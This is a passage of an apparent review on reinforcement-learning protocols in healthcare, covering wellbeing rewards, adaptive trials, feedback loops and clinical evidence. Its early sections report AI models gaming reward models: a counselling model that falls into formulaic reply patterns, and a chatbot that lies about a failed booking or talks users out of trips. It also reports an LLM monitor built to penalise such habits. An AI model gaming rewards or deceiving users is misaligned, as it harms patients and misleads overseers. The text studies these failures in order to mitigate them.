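One response is to have an expert provide the rating instead of the user. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) at Sword Health, a digital care company, tested this with a counselling model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a reward model to predict which of two replies a clinical psychologist would prefer, then trained the counselling model to score highly on it. They periodically checked the counselling model on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations.

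The predicted preference rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and over 90% showed at least one of 20 patterns that seemed to raise the reward model's score, such as combining several questions into one. Each pattern does little harm once, but a patient is likely to notice the same formula in every reply.

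Most of the loss was in style. The score for communication problems specific to AI fell from 3.29 for the best version to an average of 2.52 near the end of training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. This failure was milder than the one Williams and colleagues produced, perhaps because psychologists don't reward encouragement to take drugs, and because the counsellor can't learn anything exploitable about the individual rater from the reward model.

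Baldo and colleagues then added a monitor. Every five steps, another language model read 32 sample replies, looked for habits that the reward seemed to encourage and wrote a penalty for any new one. Each penalty that applied to a reply reduced its reward by 0.5. With the monitor, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80. This experiment also used a benchmark score as a proxy for patients' wellbeing, which it did not measure.

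Adding jargon to transcripts did not fool the judge in *TherapyGym* (2026), a language model that scores sessions for their fidelity to cognitive behavioural therapy. When the developers added terms from the therapy's vocabulary to 320 sessions, raising the average from 1.87 to 6.38 per session, the score fell slightly, from 0.2317 to 0.2282. However, an algorithm trained for thousands of rounds to maximise the judge's score could try many other tricks, and the developers acknowledge that subtler forms of gaming remain possible.

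Evaluations with real users have a different weakness. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) examines Ash, an AI for mental health support, by comparing users' life satisfaction, relationships, sleep and daily activity at the start and after four weeks. These outcomes are sensible, and broader than a rating of the chat. But people tend to download such an app in a bad week, and someone who starts at a low point will usually score higher a month later whatever they do. This is regression to the mean, which also explains why a protocol picked for its high score tends to do worse afterwards. Comparing each user's scores before and after can't separate that rebound from the app's effect, and it may leave out poor results from users who quit before week four.

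None of these studies trained a system on patients' own mood and then checked whether the patients recovered.

### Pain scores as hospital targets

Medicine has already tried rewarding people, rather than algorithms, for the wellbeing patients report. In the 1990s, American specialists campaigned for hospitals to treat pain as a "fifth vital sign" because doctors often ignored it. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced pain standards in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later asked patients how well staff had controlled their pain, and from 2012 the answers affected its payments to hospitals.

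Vila and colleagues reported in 2005 on a cancer hospital that had begun to treat pain by a fixed rule based on patients' pain ratings from 0 to 10. Patients became more satisfied with their pain treatment, but cases of oversedation from opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 days of inpatient care. Oversedation remained rare, and the study compared one hospital before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the increase. It is still the closest human parallel to a protocol driven by a wellbeing score.

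Broader studies disagree on whether more satisfied patients fare better. Fenton and colleagues, in *The Cost of Satisfaction* (2012), followed 51,946 American adults and found that the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on care than the least satisfied and had a higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% interval 1.05 to 1.53). The analysis adjusted for recorded health, but sicker people may like their doctors more because they see them more often. Glickman and colleagues (2010) instead found that higher satisfaction went with lower mortality among 6,467 heart attack patients at 25 hospitals. Schwartz and colleagues (2014) found no link between painkillers and satisfaction among 4,749 emergency patients, which counts against the idea that doctors can raise their ratings by giving opioids.

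Satisfied patients may well get better care in hospitals that aren't trying to raise satisfaction scores, but these correlations can't settle whether that link holds once hospitals do try, which is the concern behind Goodhart's law. Medicare removed the pain questions from its payment formula for 2018 to end any perceived pressure to prescribe opioids, although it said it knew of no study showing that the questions had increased opioid prescribing. Critics of such decisions rightly point out that hospitals measured pain because they had undertreated it, and that ending the measurement doesn't solve that problem.

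### Testing the remedies

Using several outcomes helps if their errors are unrelated. In the earlier example, only 60% of the variance in a single score was true variance, so an apparent 10 points was really 6. The average of three such scores with unrelated errors would have 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4/3), or 82%, true variance, so an apparent 10 points would really be 8.2. But three questions on the same screen after the same pleasant chat share most of their error, so the real figure would stay near 6. Measures of different kinds are more informative. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the warm models did better on engagement and showed no clear difference in helpfulness, but the attachment results were concerning.

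A clinic can also withhold some measures from training and use them only as a check. This worked for Baldo and colleagues, who could see the benchmark falling while the reward rose and would have known when to stop, but not for Williams and colleagues, whose outside tests didn't cover the harm. A withheld measure also becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between versions. If a team compares 50 versions on it and keeps the best, the measure has become a target, and the selection introduces regressional error. Anderson and colleagues recommend outcomes that arrive after the conversation, such as regret and progress towards a goal. These are harder to inflate with a pleasant reply, but they bring back the problems of delay and missing patients described in the previous section.

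A third approach limits how far a protocol may depart from usual care. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true benefit:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy, r is the correlation between proxy and goal under that policy, and χ² measures how far the new protocol's mix of states and actions departs from the old one. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the bound is (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, so patients gain at least half a standard deviation. If χ² rises to 4, the bound becomes (1 − 1.2) ÷ 0.8, which is negative, so it no longer guarantees that patients gain at all.

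The choice of distance measure matters for small groups of vulnerable patients. Suppose a chatbot changes its behaviour only towards 2% of users, and always gives them a reply that the base version gave 1% of the time. KL divergence, the usual measure in language-model training, is then 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09, which looks harmless. The χ² measure is 0.02 × 99, or about 2, because it gives much more weight to replies that were rare in the base version. In the simulations, limiting χ² generally worked as well as limiting KL, or better.

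In practice, r is hard to calculate because doing so requires measuring the true goal in at least some patients. The results in the table use whichever strength of limit turned out best for true health, so they also depend on knowing the true goal. A limit also preserves the faults of usual care. If doctors routinely undertreat pain, a system that stays close to their decisions will undertreat it too.

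Hard exclusions work for a drug that a patient must never receive, but they are difficult to apply to conversation because nobody can list every sentence that might encourage someone to drink. Williams and colleagues tried using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. In a booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying that a failed booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Adding ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved scores on safety tests.

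Preventing the algorithm from controlling how wellbeing is measured is both easy and valuable. The designer can send questionnaires on a separate random schedule, use wording that the protocol can't alter, and follow up with people who have left the app. These steps stop the algorithm from manipulating the timing of questionnaires and make drop-out visible. They don't address flattery or response shift, which affect the patient rather than the questionnaire.

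The last remedy is to let patients say what they want. Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968, asks each patient to set goals and scores each from −2 to +2, where 0 means the expected result. With weights w and results x, the standard formula is

T = 50 + 10 Σwx ÷ √(0.7 Σw² + 0.3 (Σw)²)

Suppose a patient wants to walk to the shops and to sleep through the night, and gives both goals equal weight. If she does somewhat better than expected on the first (+1) and as expected on the second (0), her score is 56. If the app had persuaded her to set such easy goals that she far exceeded both, her score would have been 75. A patient's goals protect against a designer's mistaken idea of wellbeing, but only if somebody other than the rewarded system helps to set them.

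Anderson and colleagues propose letting patients also choose how the system treats them. A patient could ask for a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks along, or a coach who challenges them, and could overrule the coach. This answers the charge of paternalism better than a hidden rule that the system knows best. They have not tested the proposal, however, and a person in a crisis may choose the concierge even if a coach would help more.

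### Why self-report remains indispensable

Protocols should still take account of what patients say. Pain, fatigue and despair are experiences, and every other measure of them is an estimate that researchers check against self-report. A system that drops the questionnaire still optimises whatever measures are left, such as steps, hospital visits or spending. The Medicaid protocol that almost stopped recommending food and housing help shows how much those measures can omit.

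Patients' reports also improve care when nobody is rewarded for better scores. Basch and colleagues (2016) randomised 766 people on chemotherapy at a New York cancer centre either to usual care or to regular symptom reporting on a computer, which alerted a nurse when a symptom became severe. Quality of life improved in 34% of the reporting group and 18% of the usual-care group, while 34% of the reporting group visited an emergency department, compared with 41% of the usual-care group. The trial took place at a single specialist centre, and patients rated their own quality of life knowing which group they were in. But a change in how people fill in forms would not easily explain the fewer emergency visits.

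The nurses in that trial used a bad score as a reason to call the patient. In reinforcement learning terms, the report was part of the state, and a patient who admitted to feeling worse got more help. If the same report is the reward, the system is trained to raise the score. A clinic can use self-report in both ways, but an honest answer of "worse" then both signals that the patient needs help and counts against the protocol, so the people who follow up on it should have no stake in the score.

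## What happens when a protocol keeps learning from the patients it treats?

Once a clinic adopts a learned protocol, the protocol influences which treatments patients get and therefore the data the next version learns from. Version 1 learns from doctors' own choices. Version 2 adds data from a year in which doctors followed version 1, and version 3 adds another year under version 2. If version 1 wrongly leaves out a good drug, the clinic stops collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

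### An unlucky first sample

Suppose the diabetes clinic chooses between two drugs for patients whose glucose is too high. Drug C works in 50% of them and drug D in 60%, but nobody knows these rates. D is new, so only 10 of the 100 patients in the archive took it, and by bad luck it worked in only four. The other 90 took C, which worked in 45. The clinic treats 100 similar patients a year, the doctors always follow the protocol, and C keeps working in half of the patients who take it.

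| Version | Patients on C so far | Estimate for C | Patients on D so far | Estimate for D | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 50% ± 10 | 10 | 40% ± 30 | C for everyone |
| 2 | 190 | 50% ± 7 | 10 | 40% ± 30 | C for everyone |
| 3 | 290 | 50% ± 6 | 10 | 40% ± 30 | C for everyone |

New records make the estimate for C more precise every year but leave the estimate for D unchanged. Each year, 10 patients who would have done well on D do badly on C, and the records don't show it. Such bad luck in early results is not rare, since a drug that works in 60% of patients will work in four or fewer of the first ten about one time in six.

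Repeated refinement can preserve underestimates of a drug indefinitely, but it corrects overestimates. If D were the worse drug and its first ten patients had happened to do well, version 1 would recommend it to everyone, and a year of results would reveal the error.

The clinic might also discard its old archive because care has since changed. Version 2 would then have no patients on D, a complete loss of coverage.

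### Deliberate randomisation

The clinic can avoid this trap by continuing to give each drug to some patients at random. If 10 of its 100 patients get D each year, D will work in six of them on average. The running estimate for D then rises from 40% to 50% after one year and to 53% after two, which puts it ahead of C. If D really worked in only 40% of patients, the clinic would get one fewer good result a year by testing it. Finding out that D is better lets the clinic move the other 90 patients to it and get nine more good results a year.

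Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, assigns each treatment with a probability equal to its chance of being the best one, given the data so far. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, D has about a 29% chance of being better than C, given the archive, so about 29 of the next 100 patients would get D. As results accumulate, this chance approaches 0 or 1 and the experimentation fades.

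Designers often stop it from fading completely. Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, describe how HeartSteps, an app that suggests short walks, decides whether to send a suggestion:

probability of sending = Φ((μ − η) ÷ σ), kept between 0.2 and 0.8

Here μ is the estimated benefit of a suggestion in the user's current state, σ is the uncertainty of that estimate, and η is a margin for the delayed harm of sending too many suggestions. Φ uses the bell curve to convert the result into a probability. If μ exceeds the margin by 2σ, Φ gives 98% and the upper limit lowers it to 80%. The limits keep both options under test, so the algorithm can detect when a suggestion that used to fail begins to work. They also keep the weight of any single decision in a later analysis at 5 or below.

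The drawback is that the app makes the choice it estimates to be worse at least 20% of the time. With a walking suggestion, the user loses little. But if one of two sepsis treatments raised mortality by 5 percentage points, giving it to 200 of 1,000 patients would cause 10 deaths. A hospital can justify randomising only while well-informed doctors would accept either option for that patient, and it has to stop once the evidence favours one of them. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that even when the options are harmless, experimentation can burden people until they abandon the system. Designers also exclude some actions altogether. For example, HeartSteps sends nothing when the phone's sensors suggest that the user is driving.

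### Why ordinary confidence intervals fail

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the number of patients who get a drug doesn't depend on how earlier patients fared. A protocol that learns as it goes violates this assumption. Suppose a drug works half the time, and the clinic tries it on a second patient only if the first does well. Half the time the first patient does badly and the estimated success rate is 0%. A quarter of the time both patients do well and the estimate is 100%, and a quarter of the time only the first does and the estimate is 50%. These estimates average 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%. The average is too low because the clinic stops collecting data after a failure, which leaves the low estimate in place, but keeps collecting after a success, which can lower the high one.

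An analyst can correct this bias if the clinic randomises and records the probabilities it used. Suppose the clinic treats a second patient with a probability of 0.8 if the first treatment succeeded and 0.2 if it failed. The plain average is still too low, at 42.5%. To correct it, the analyst multiplies the second result by 1.25 if the first was a success and by 5 if it was a failure, or counts it as zero if there was no second patient. The analyst then adds the first result and always divides by two. This estimate averages exactly 50%.

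A large sample doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (Kelly Zhang, Lucas Janson and Susan Murphy, 2020) showed that when treatments are equally good, the usual estimate of a treatment effect doesn't settle into a bell curve as the sample grows under common adaptive algorithms. Standard tests rely on that bell curve to judge whether a difference could be due to chance, so they can fail when the treatments don't differ. The paper proposes estimating the effect separately in each batch of patients treated under the same version of the protocol, standardising those estimates and then combining them.

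If an algorithm pools data across patients and one person responds well to a prompt, the next update may give everyone else more prompts. The patients' records then depend on one another, and an analysis that treats them as independent can produce confidence intervals of the wrong width.

### Changing patients and fading effects

Adaptive treatment can also make an effect of time look like an effect of a drug. Suppose drugs C and D are equally good, but patients arrive in better health as the year goes on, so that either drug works in 40% of them in the first half and 60% in the second. The clinic treats 100 patients in each half and raises D's share from 20% to 80%. Over the year, D works in 8 + 48 = 56 of 100 patients and C in 32 + 12 = 44 of 100. The 12-point difference arises entirely because the clinic used D more when patients were healthier. Comparing the drugs within each half removes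 the difference, but this is possible only because some patients got each drug in both halves.

Messages pose a similar problem because people get used to them. In the first HeartSteps trial, Klasnja and colleagues (2019) found that suggestions had their largest effect at the start and that it faded over the following weeks. An algorithm that learns mostly from people's first weeks will therefore expect too much of later messages. HeartSteps tries to account for this with a running measure of recent messages:

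dose now = 0.95 × previous dose + 1 if the app has just sent a message

With five decisions a day, a message still counts for 77% of its original weight after one day and 17% after a week. The margin η depends on this dose, so the app can send fewer messages when it has recently sent many.

Patients' routines change too. Oralytics, an app that encourages toothbrushing, asked people for their usual brushing times at the start of its trial and timed its prompts by them. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) points out that these reported times can stop matching people's actual habits. A prompt meant to arrive before brushing may then arrive afterwards, and the algorithm may treat prompts as ineffective for that person when only the timing is wrong.

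### Doctors who override or follow the advice

If doctors always follow the protocol, coverage disappears, as it did for drug D. Overrides restore some of it, but the records may omit the doctors' reasons for them. Suppose the clinic's doctors reject the advice to use C for ten patients with especially stubborn disease and give them D instead. In such patients, C would work in 20% and D in 30%. D works in three of the ten, which lowers the running estimate of its success rate from 40% to 35%, even though it was the better choice for these patients.

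*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* treats doctors and software as a joint policy, and recommends that studies specify how they will analyse overrides and whether the software's advice alters later training data. At a minimum, the clinic needs to log both the recommendation and the treatment the patient received. If it randomises the recommendation, it can compare patients by what the protocol recommended, whether or not their doctors followed it. The doctors' reasons for overriding don't bias this comparison, but it measures the effect of giving the advice rather than the effect of the treatment.

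Doctors can also make a harmful protocol look accurate by following it. Suppose 50% of patients with a marker survive with intensive treatment, compared with 80% of patients without it. A hospital uses a model that predicts these rates, and doctors stop treating patients with the marker because their prospects seem poor. Survival in that group falls to 20%. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better, and a version retrained on the new records will predict 20% survival for these patients, making treatment look even less worthwhile.

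Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) call such models harmful self-fulfilling prophecies in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They also show that if a model's predicted rates match the observed rates both before and after its introduction, it left outcomes unchanged and so can't have improved decisions. A hospital that checks only whether its model is still accurate could therefore keep a harmful model and withdraw a helpful one.

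Adam and colleagues (2022) studied updates to such models in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*. If a doctor trusts a false alarm and records the diagnosis it suggests, the next version is trained on that diagnosis as if it were correct. Both papers concern prediction models, but a protocol that learns from its own records faces the same risk whenever its advice influences treatment or what the doctor writes down.

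### How a micro-randomised trial works

A micro-randomised trial randomises the same person again at every decision, often several times a day. The first HeartSteps trial followed 37 inactive adults for 42 days. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* explains that the app decided at random, up to five times a day and about two and a half hours apart, whether to send an activity suggestion. It sent nothing if a person was unavailable, for example because they were already walking. This schedule allows up to 37 × 42 × 5 = 7,770 randomised decisions.

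With a fixed probability of sending, the effect of a suggestion at decision t is

E[Yₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = 1, Iₜ = 1] − E[Yₜ₊₁ | Aₜ = 0, Iₜ = 1]

Y is the step count soon after the decision, A is 1 if the app sends a suggestion, and I is 1 if the person is available. Suggestions are assigned at random, so good weather or a free afternoon can't systematically favour either side of the comparison. Researchers can also check whether the effect depends on the time of day or fades over the weeks. The many decisions make the comparison more precise, but they come from only 37 people.

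The design gives much weaker evidence of lasting benefit. A suggestion at three o'clock may only bring forward a walk the person would have taken at five, raising steps in the next half hour but not the day's total. The systematic review *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity* covers apps that adapt their support to the moment, with or without reinforcement learning. In it, four micro-randomised trials found more steps within 30 to 60 minutes of a prompt and three found no change. Four conventional trials together gave an average gain of 534 steps a day, but the 95% interval ran from −79 to 1,147, and their results differed widely.

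### Three systems in use

Three trials put reinforcement learning into daily use with patients or people at risk of disease.

| Trial | Participants | Follow-up | Reward | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, second version | 91 | 90 days analysed | Steps in the next 30 minutes | Moments without a suggestion |
| Oralytics | 79 (72 analysed) | 70 days | Brushing, adjusted for later effects of prompts | Moments without a prompt |
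| REINFORCE | 60 | 6 months | Share of the previous day's pills taken | A group without motivational messages |

HeartSteps and Oralytics measured near-term behaviour. REINFORCE used a longer-term measure, average daily pill-taking over six months, but this was still a measure of behaviour rather than health.

The second version of HeartSteps was for people with mildly raised blood pressure. According to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019), its designers used data from the first trial to set the algorithm's starting estimates. Users wore a tracker for a week, then received suggestions with a fixed 25% probability for another week. After that the algorithm took over, updating its estimates every night from each user's own data. The reward was the logarithm of the step count, so going from 100 to 200 steps counted about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

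Ghosh and colleagues asked whether the algorithm had really adapted to its users or only appeared to. Among 63 users with enough reliable data, they found 18 for whom the algorithm's forecasts favoured the same choice at least 90% of the time. They then simulated the trial 500 times with suggestions that had no effect. About 20% of these simulations gave a more extreme count than 18, so the original count could easily be due to chance.

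The direction of the forecasts was more convincing. For 17 of the 18 users, the algorithm favoured sending a suggestion, and none of the 500 simulations produced that many. In the simulations, the algorithm more often favoured sending nothing, probably because the margin η counts against a suggestion that has no effect. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the 18 users individually, the pattern held for 13.

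They also tested whether the algorithm used information about the user's situation. For 39 of 60 users, its forecasts consistently depended on how much their recent step counts varied at that time of day. No simulation without such an effect produced as many. The designers had expected app use to matter too, but the forecasts consistently depended on it for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than chance alone usually produced.

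This is good evidence that the algorithm learned something, but weaker evidence that users needed it. If suggestions help 17 people at nearly every moment, a rule that always sends suggestions would work as well for those people. The simulations also reused the unexplained variation in each user's real step counts, so they accounted only for chance in the algorithm's own random choices. A longer study would not settle the question by itself. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* describes a year-long HeartSteps trial in which everyone uses the app, so the trial has no group without the app for comparison at the end of the year.

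*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles who used toothbrushes with sensors. Twice a day, the algorithm randomised whether to send a prompt, with probabilities that depended on recent brushing, recent prompts, the time of day and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The algorithm made only 140 decisions per person, so it pooled everyone's data and updated a single shared model every Sunday.

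In simulations based on the trial's data, pooling gave an average brushing score of 69.7 seconds, compared with 69.4 seconds when the algorithm learned separately for each person. Trella and colleagues conclude that pooling was worthwhile. The difference is larger than the simulation's random error, but an extra 0.3 seconds of brushing is unlikely to affect dental health.

The researchers applied the same kind of test as in HeartSteps to 16 situations. The algorithm had learned to send evening prompts to people who brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app, and chance didn't explain this. It had also learned that morning prompts were ineffective for people who already brushed well, had received more prompts and had opened the app. A third pattern looked just as persuasive on a graph. Morning prompts seemed increasingly useful for poor brushers who had received more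 prompts but hadn't opened the app. But the same pattern appeared by chance in simulations without any such effect.

The simulator's designers assumed that a prompt could never make brushing worse, so it couldn't represent a person who brushes less because the prompts are irritating. Trella and colleagues left the trial's planned main analysis to a separate publication, so their results concern what the algorithm learned, not whether Oralytics improved brushing.

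Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial* describes a 19-week follow-up trial that compares digital coaching with a control group given ordinary instruction and standard feedback on brushing. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a planned enrolment of 230 people and a completion date of September 2027. The coaching combines the learning algorithm with small incentives and educational material, so the trial wouldn't show which part produced a benefit.

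*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports REINFORCE, a randomised trial of 60 people with type 2 diabetes and an HbA1c of at least 7.5%. Electronic bottles recorded when they took their pills. In the intervention group, an algorithm chose the features of a daily text message, such as a positive or negative tone, a mention of loved ones, or feedback on how many days the person had taken their pills that week.

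Over six months, patients took 74.3% of their doses in the intervention group and 67.7% in the control group, a gain of 6.6 percentage points with an interval of roughly −9 to 22. Adjusting for differences between the groups at the start raised the gain to 13.6 points (95% interval 1.7 to 27.1). Adjustment is reasonable in a small trial with uneven groups, but a result that doubles because of it is fragile. Adherence also varied more between patients than the researchers had expected, with a standard deviation of about 30 points instead of 12.5. With that much variation, detecting a 10-point gain would take about 140 patients per group.

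The control group in REINFORCE got no motivational messages, so the trial can't show whether learning added anything to ordinary texts, as Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge. The DIAMANTE trial did include a group that received randomly chosen messages. For patients with an HbA1c between 7.5% and 9%, the reported gain is 36.6 points in the REINFORCE abstract but 33.6 in the main text. This discrepancy is another reason for caution about that subgroup.

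Lauffenburger and colleagues cite as evidence of learning that the share of daily variation in pill-taking explained by message features rose to over 40%. But an algorithm can get better at predicting who takes their pills without getting more patients to take them. Adherence was 91% on days when patients got feedback about their recent pill-taking and 90% on the following day, compared with 76–82% for the other message features. The patients who got that feedback may already have been more reliable. Simulations like those for HeartSteps could help to distinguish this from an effect of the feedback.

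### Practical safeguards

A protocol that keeps changing needs rules that the team sets before treating the first patient. One is a fixed update schedule, such as every night in HeartSteps or every Sunday in Oralytics. If a team can update whenever it likes, it may react to a run of good or bad luck, and nobody can later reconstruct which protocol the patients received. A schedule also gives reviewers a defined version to examine before they approve an update.

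Software failures need planned responses too. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards in Oralytics and MiWaves. MiWaves is an app that decides twice a day whether to send messages about cannabis use (*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, 2025). Each morning, Oralytics prepared a backup schedule of prompts for the rest of a person's time in the trial. When the algorithm crashed, which happened twice, phones used the latest schedule they had saved. If the system couldn't build a schedule, it sent each prompt with a probability of 50%. It stored malformed data but kept them out of the updates.

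These fallbacks kept the intervention running and preserved the randomisation. A 50% coin toss has a known probability, so an analyst can use those decisions as long as the log records that the fallback made them. In MiWaves, by contrast, staff removed some fraudulent participants on the first day but the algorithm still counted them as active, and one person got the option meant for another. An analyst who used the wrong person's probability for that decision would weight it incorrectly.

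Trella and colleagues sort problems by severity. The most serious include an unreasonable number of prompts and probabilities outside the permitted range. Neither occurred in the two trials, but the MiWaves system crashed twice because it ran low on memory, and the team added an alert for low memory. A useful log records the state the algorithm used for each decision, the algorithm's version, the probability of each option, the option chosen and whether the patient actually received it. The last item matters because Oralytics once sent blank schedules to some phones although the algorithm was working correctly.

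None of these measures can show whether version 5 is better than no learned protocol. To find out, the clinic can keep a permanent comparison group by randomly assigning a small share of new patients to a fixed standard of care. Comparing this year's patients with last year's is easier, but it mixes the protocol's effect with changes in patients, staff and other treatments.

Comparisons with such a group take years to become precise. Suppose a clinic treats 1,000 patients a year, assigns 10% of them to the comparison group, and about half of all patients do well. After one year, the difference between the groups has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. After five years the margin is just under 5 points, but the result is an average over five versions of the protocol. A larger group would shorten the wait but keep more patients from a protocol that may be better.

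Doctors who treat both groups may start applying the protocol's advice to everyone, which would shrink the measured difference. Randomising whole clinics reduces this problem but requires more patients. If a version proves clearly better than the fixed standard, the clinic can no longer justify withholding it from the comparison group, so that version has to become the group's new standard.

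## What clinical evidence exists, and what should be required?

Few learned protocols have guided a patient's treatment. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies published between 2016 and 2026. In 45 of them, researchers evaluated the protocol only on past records, in two they used a simulator, and in three they tested it on people. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review of precision medicine in critical care, finds that most AI models for intensive care are also still in development or validation. Frost and colleagues' count leaves out systems that learn during care, such as HeartSteps and REINFORCE, and there may be other trials outside the 50 studies.

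### Three trials with 36 participants

| Treatment | Participants | Design | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin doses | 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes | One group, 5 days | First 24 hours against last 24 hours | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Brain stimulation | 4 people with Parkinson's disease | Sessions of 5–20 minutes at monthly visits | Sessions of continuous stimulation | 20–55% less energy, with mostly similar symptom control |
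| Bladder training | 16 men after prostate surgery | One group, 3 months | Before against after | Median leaks fell from 7 to 4 a day |

Wang and colleagues first tested their insulin protocol on the records of 40 patients, comparing its doses with those of an expert panel. The protocol's doses differed from the panel's by 1.18 units on average, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. In the trial that followed, doctors saw the protocol's recommendations and adopted 90.2% of them. Patients' glucose was between 3.9 and 10 mmol/L for 61.4% of the first day and 85.5% of the last, while the time below 3.9 barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%).

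These patients had entered hospital for glucose control, so their glucose would probably have fallen under ordinary care too. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from the protocol. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, but zero cases among 16 patients is compatible with a true risk of up to 17% over the five days. The algorithm had also learned partly by copying doctors' doses, so even a controlled trial wouldn't isolate the contribution of reinforcement learning.

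The Parkinson's trial did include a comparison within each patient. *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested a learned controller for implanted devices that send electrical pulses into the brain. Approved devices stimulate at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech. Every two seconds, the controller chose a strength between zero and the patient's usual level, based on 20 seconds of a brain signal that tends to rise with symptoms. The reward subtracted 1 whenever the signal was above a threshold, and up to 0.3 for the strength used. If later effects are ignored, full strength therefore earned a higher expected reward than no stimulation only if it lowered the chance of a high signal by more than 30 percentage points.

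At each patient's monthly visit, the researchers tested two to four learned controllers, separated by sessions of continuous stimulation. They then added the new data to that patient's records and retrained the controllers for the next visit, so this was also a trial of repeated refinement. They used hand movement, tremor and patients' ratings only for evaluation, not in the training reward.

The energy savings were statistically significant in all four patients. The evidence that symptoms were equally well controlled is weaker, because it comes mainly from tests that found no significant difference. With four patients and about 15 hours of learned stimulation in total, such tests could easily miss a real loss of symptom control. To show that a lower-energy treatment is no worse, researchers need to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and then show that the data rule out anything larger.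 Gao and colleagues were also able to compare their estimates from past data with what happened in patients, which purely retrospective studies can't do. They report that the estimates ranked the controllers accurately.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, tested an app that adjusts pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet times for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. They trained it on the bladder diaries of 150 patients. Over three months, median leakage in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 grams to 3.5. But all 16 men had had surgery within the previous six months, 11 of them only one to three months before. Fan and colleagues note that this kind of incontinence typically lasts three to 12 months, so many of the men would probably have improved without the app.

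The app's reward also depended on whether men did the exercises and used the app steadily, not on whether they leaked less, so the trial didn't test a protocol tuned on the outcome that matters to them. It does show that men will use such an app, which they did about five times a day. Fan and colleagues call their results exploratory and don't claim that the app works.

None of the three trials randomised patients between a learned protocol and usual care, and none was large enough to measure uncommon harms.

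### The AI Clinician and the OVISS rule

Researchers have taken the AI Clinician as far as bedside studies. Veeva's registry entry *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes XP1, a study in which the software ran without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. The Imperial College London protocol covers four intensive care units in two NHS trusts, and the study's aim is to confirm that the software works reliably in real time. In the follow-up study, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the software runs on dedicated computers beside patients in four units.

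In MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study*, researchers ask doctors whether the suggested dose seems right, too high or too low, whether they will change the prescription because of it, and whether they would step in if a machine were about to give that dose automatically. The answers can reveal dangerous or useless advice, but not whether patients survive more often. Neither XP1 nor XP2 has a randomised comparison that could show this.

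The evidence for the OVISS rule on when to start vasopressin is still retrospective. In a summary of the study, the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine (ESICM, 2025) reports that patients whose care matched the rule also had lower odds of kidney replacement therapy (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.46 to 0.49). An interval that narrow would require at least 30,000 independent observations, but the comparison covered 10,217 patients. The analysis probably counted many hours from the same patient as separate evidence, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

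Two randomised studies examine when to start vasopressin, but neither tests the learned rule. University of Aberdeen's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Trial* describes the comparison, mentioned earlier, of a lower and a higher starting threshold. Veeva's *Early versus late adjunctive vasopressin in septic shock* describes a Cleveland Clinic pilot, with a planned 300 patients, that uses decision-support software to compare early with late treatment. If early treatment proves better, hospitals could start the drug early in everyone who meets the threshold. To show that OVISS adds anything, a trial would have to compare it with that simple rule.

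### Six stages of evidence

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* divides the path from an idea to routine use into six stages, each of which can rule out a different kind of bad protocol.

| Stage | Question | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Do the state, actions and reward make clinical sense? | A protocol with the wrong goal, such as lower spending in place of better health |
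| Identification | Can the records support the comparison? | Advice for patients whom doctors never treated that way |
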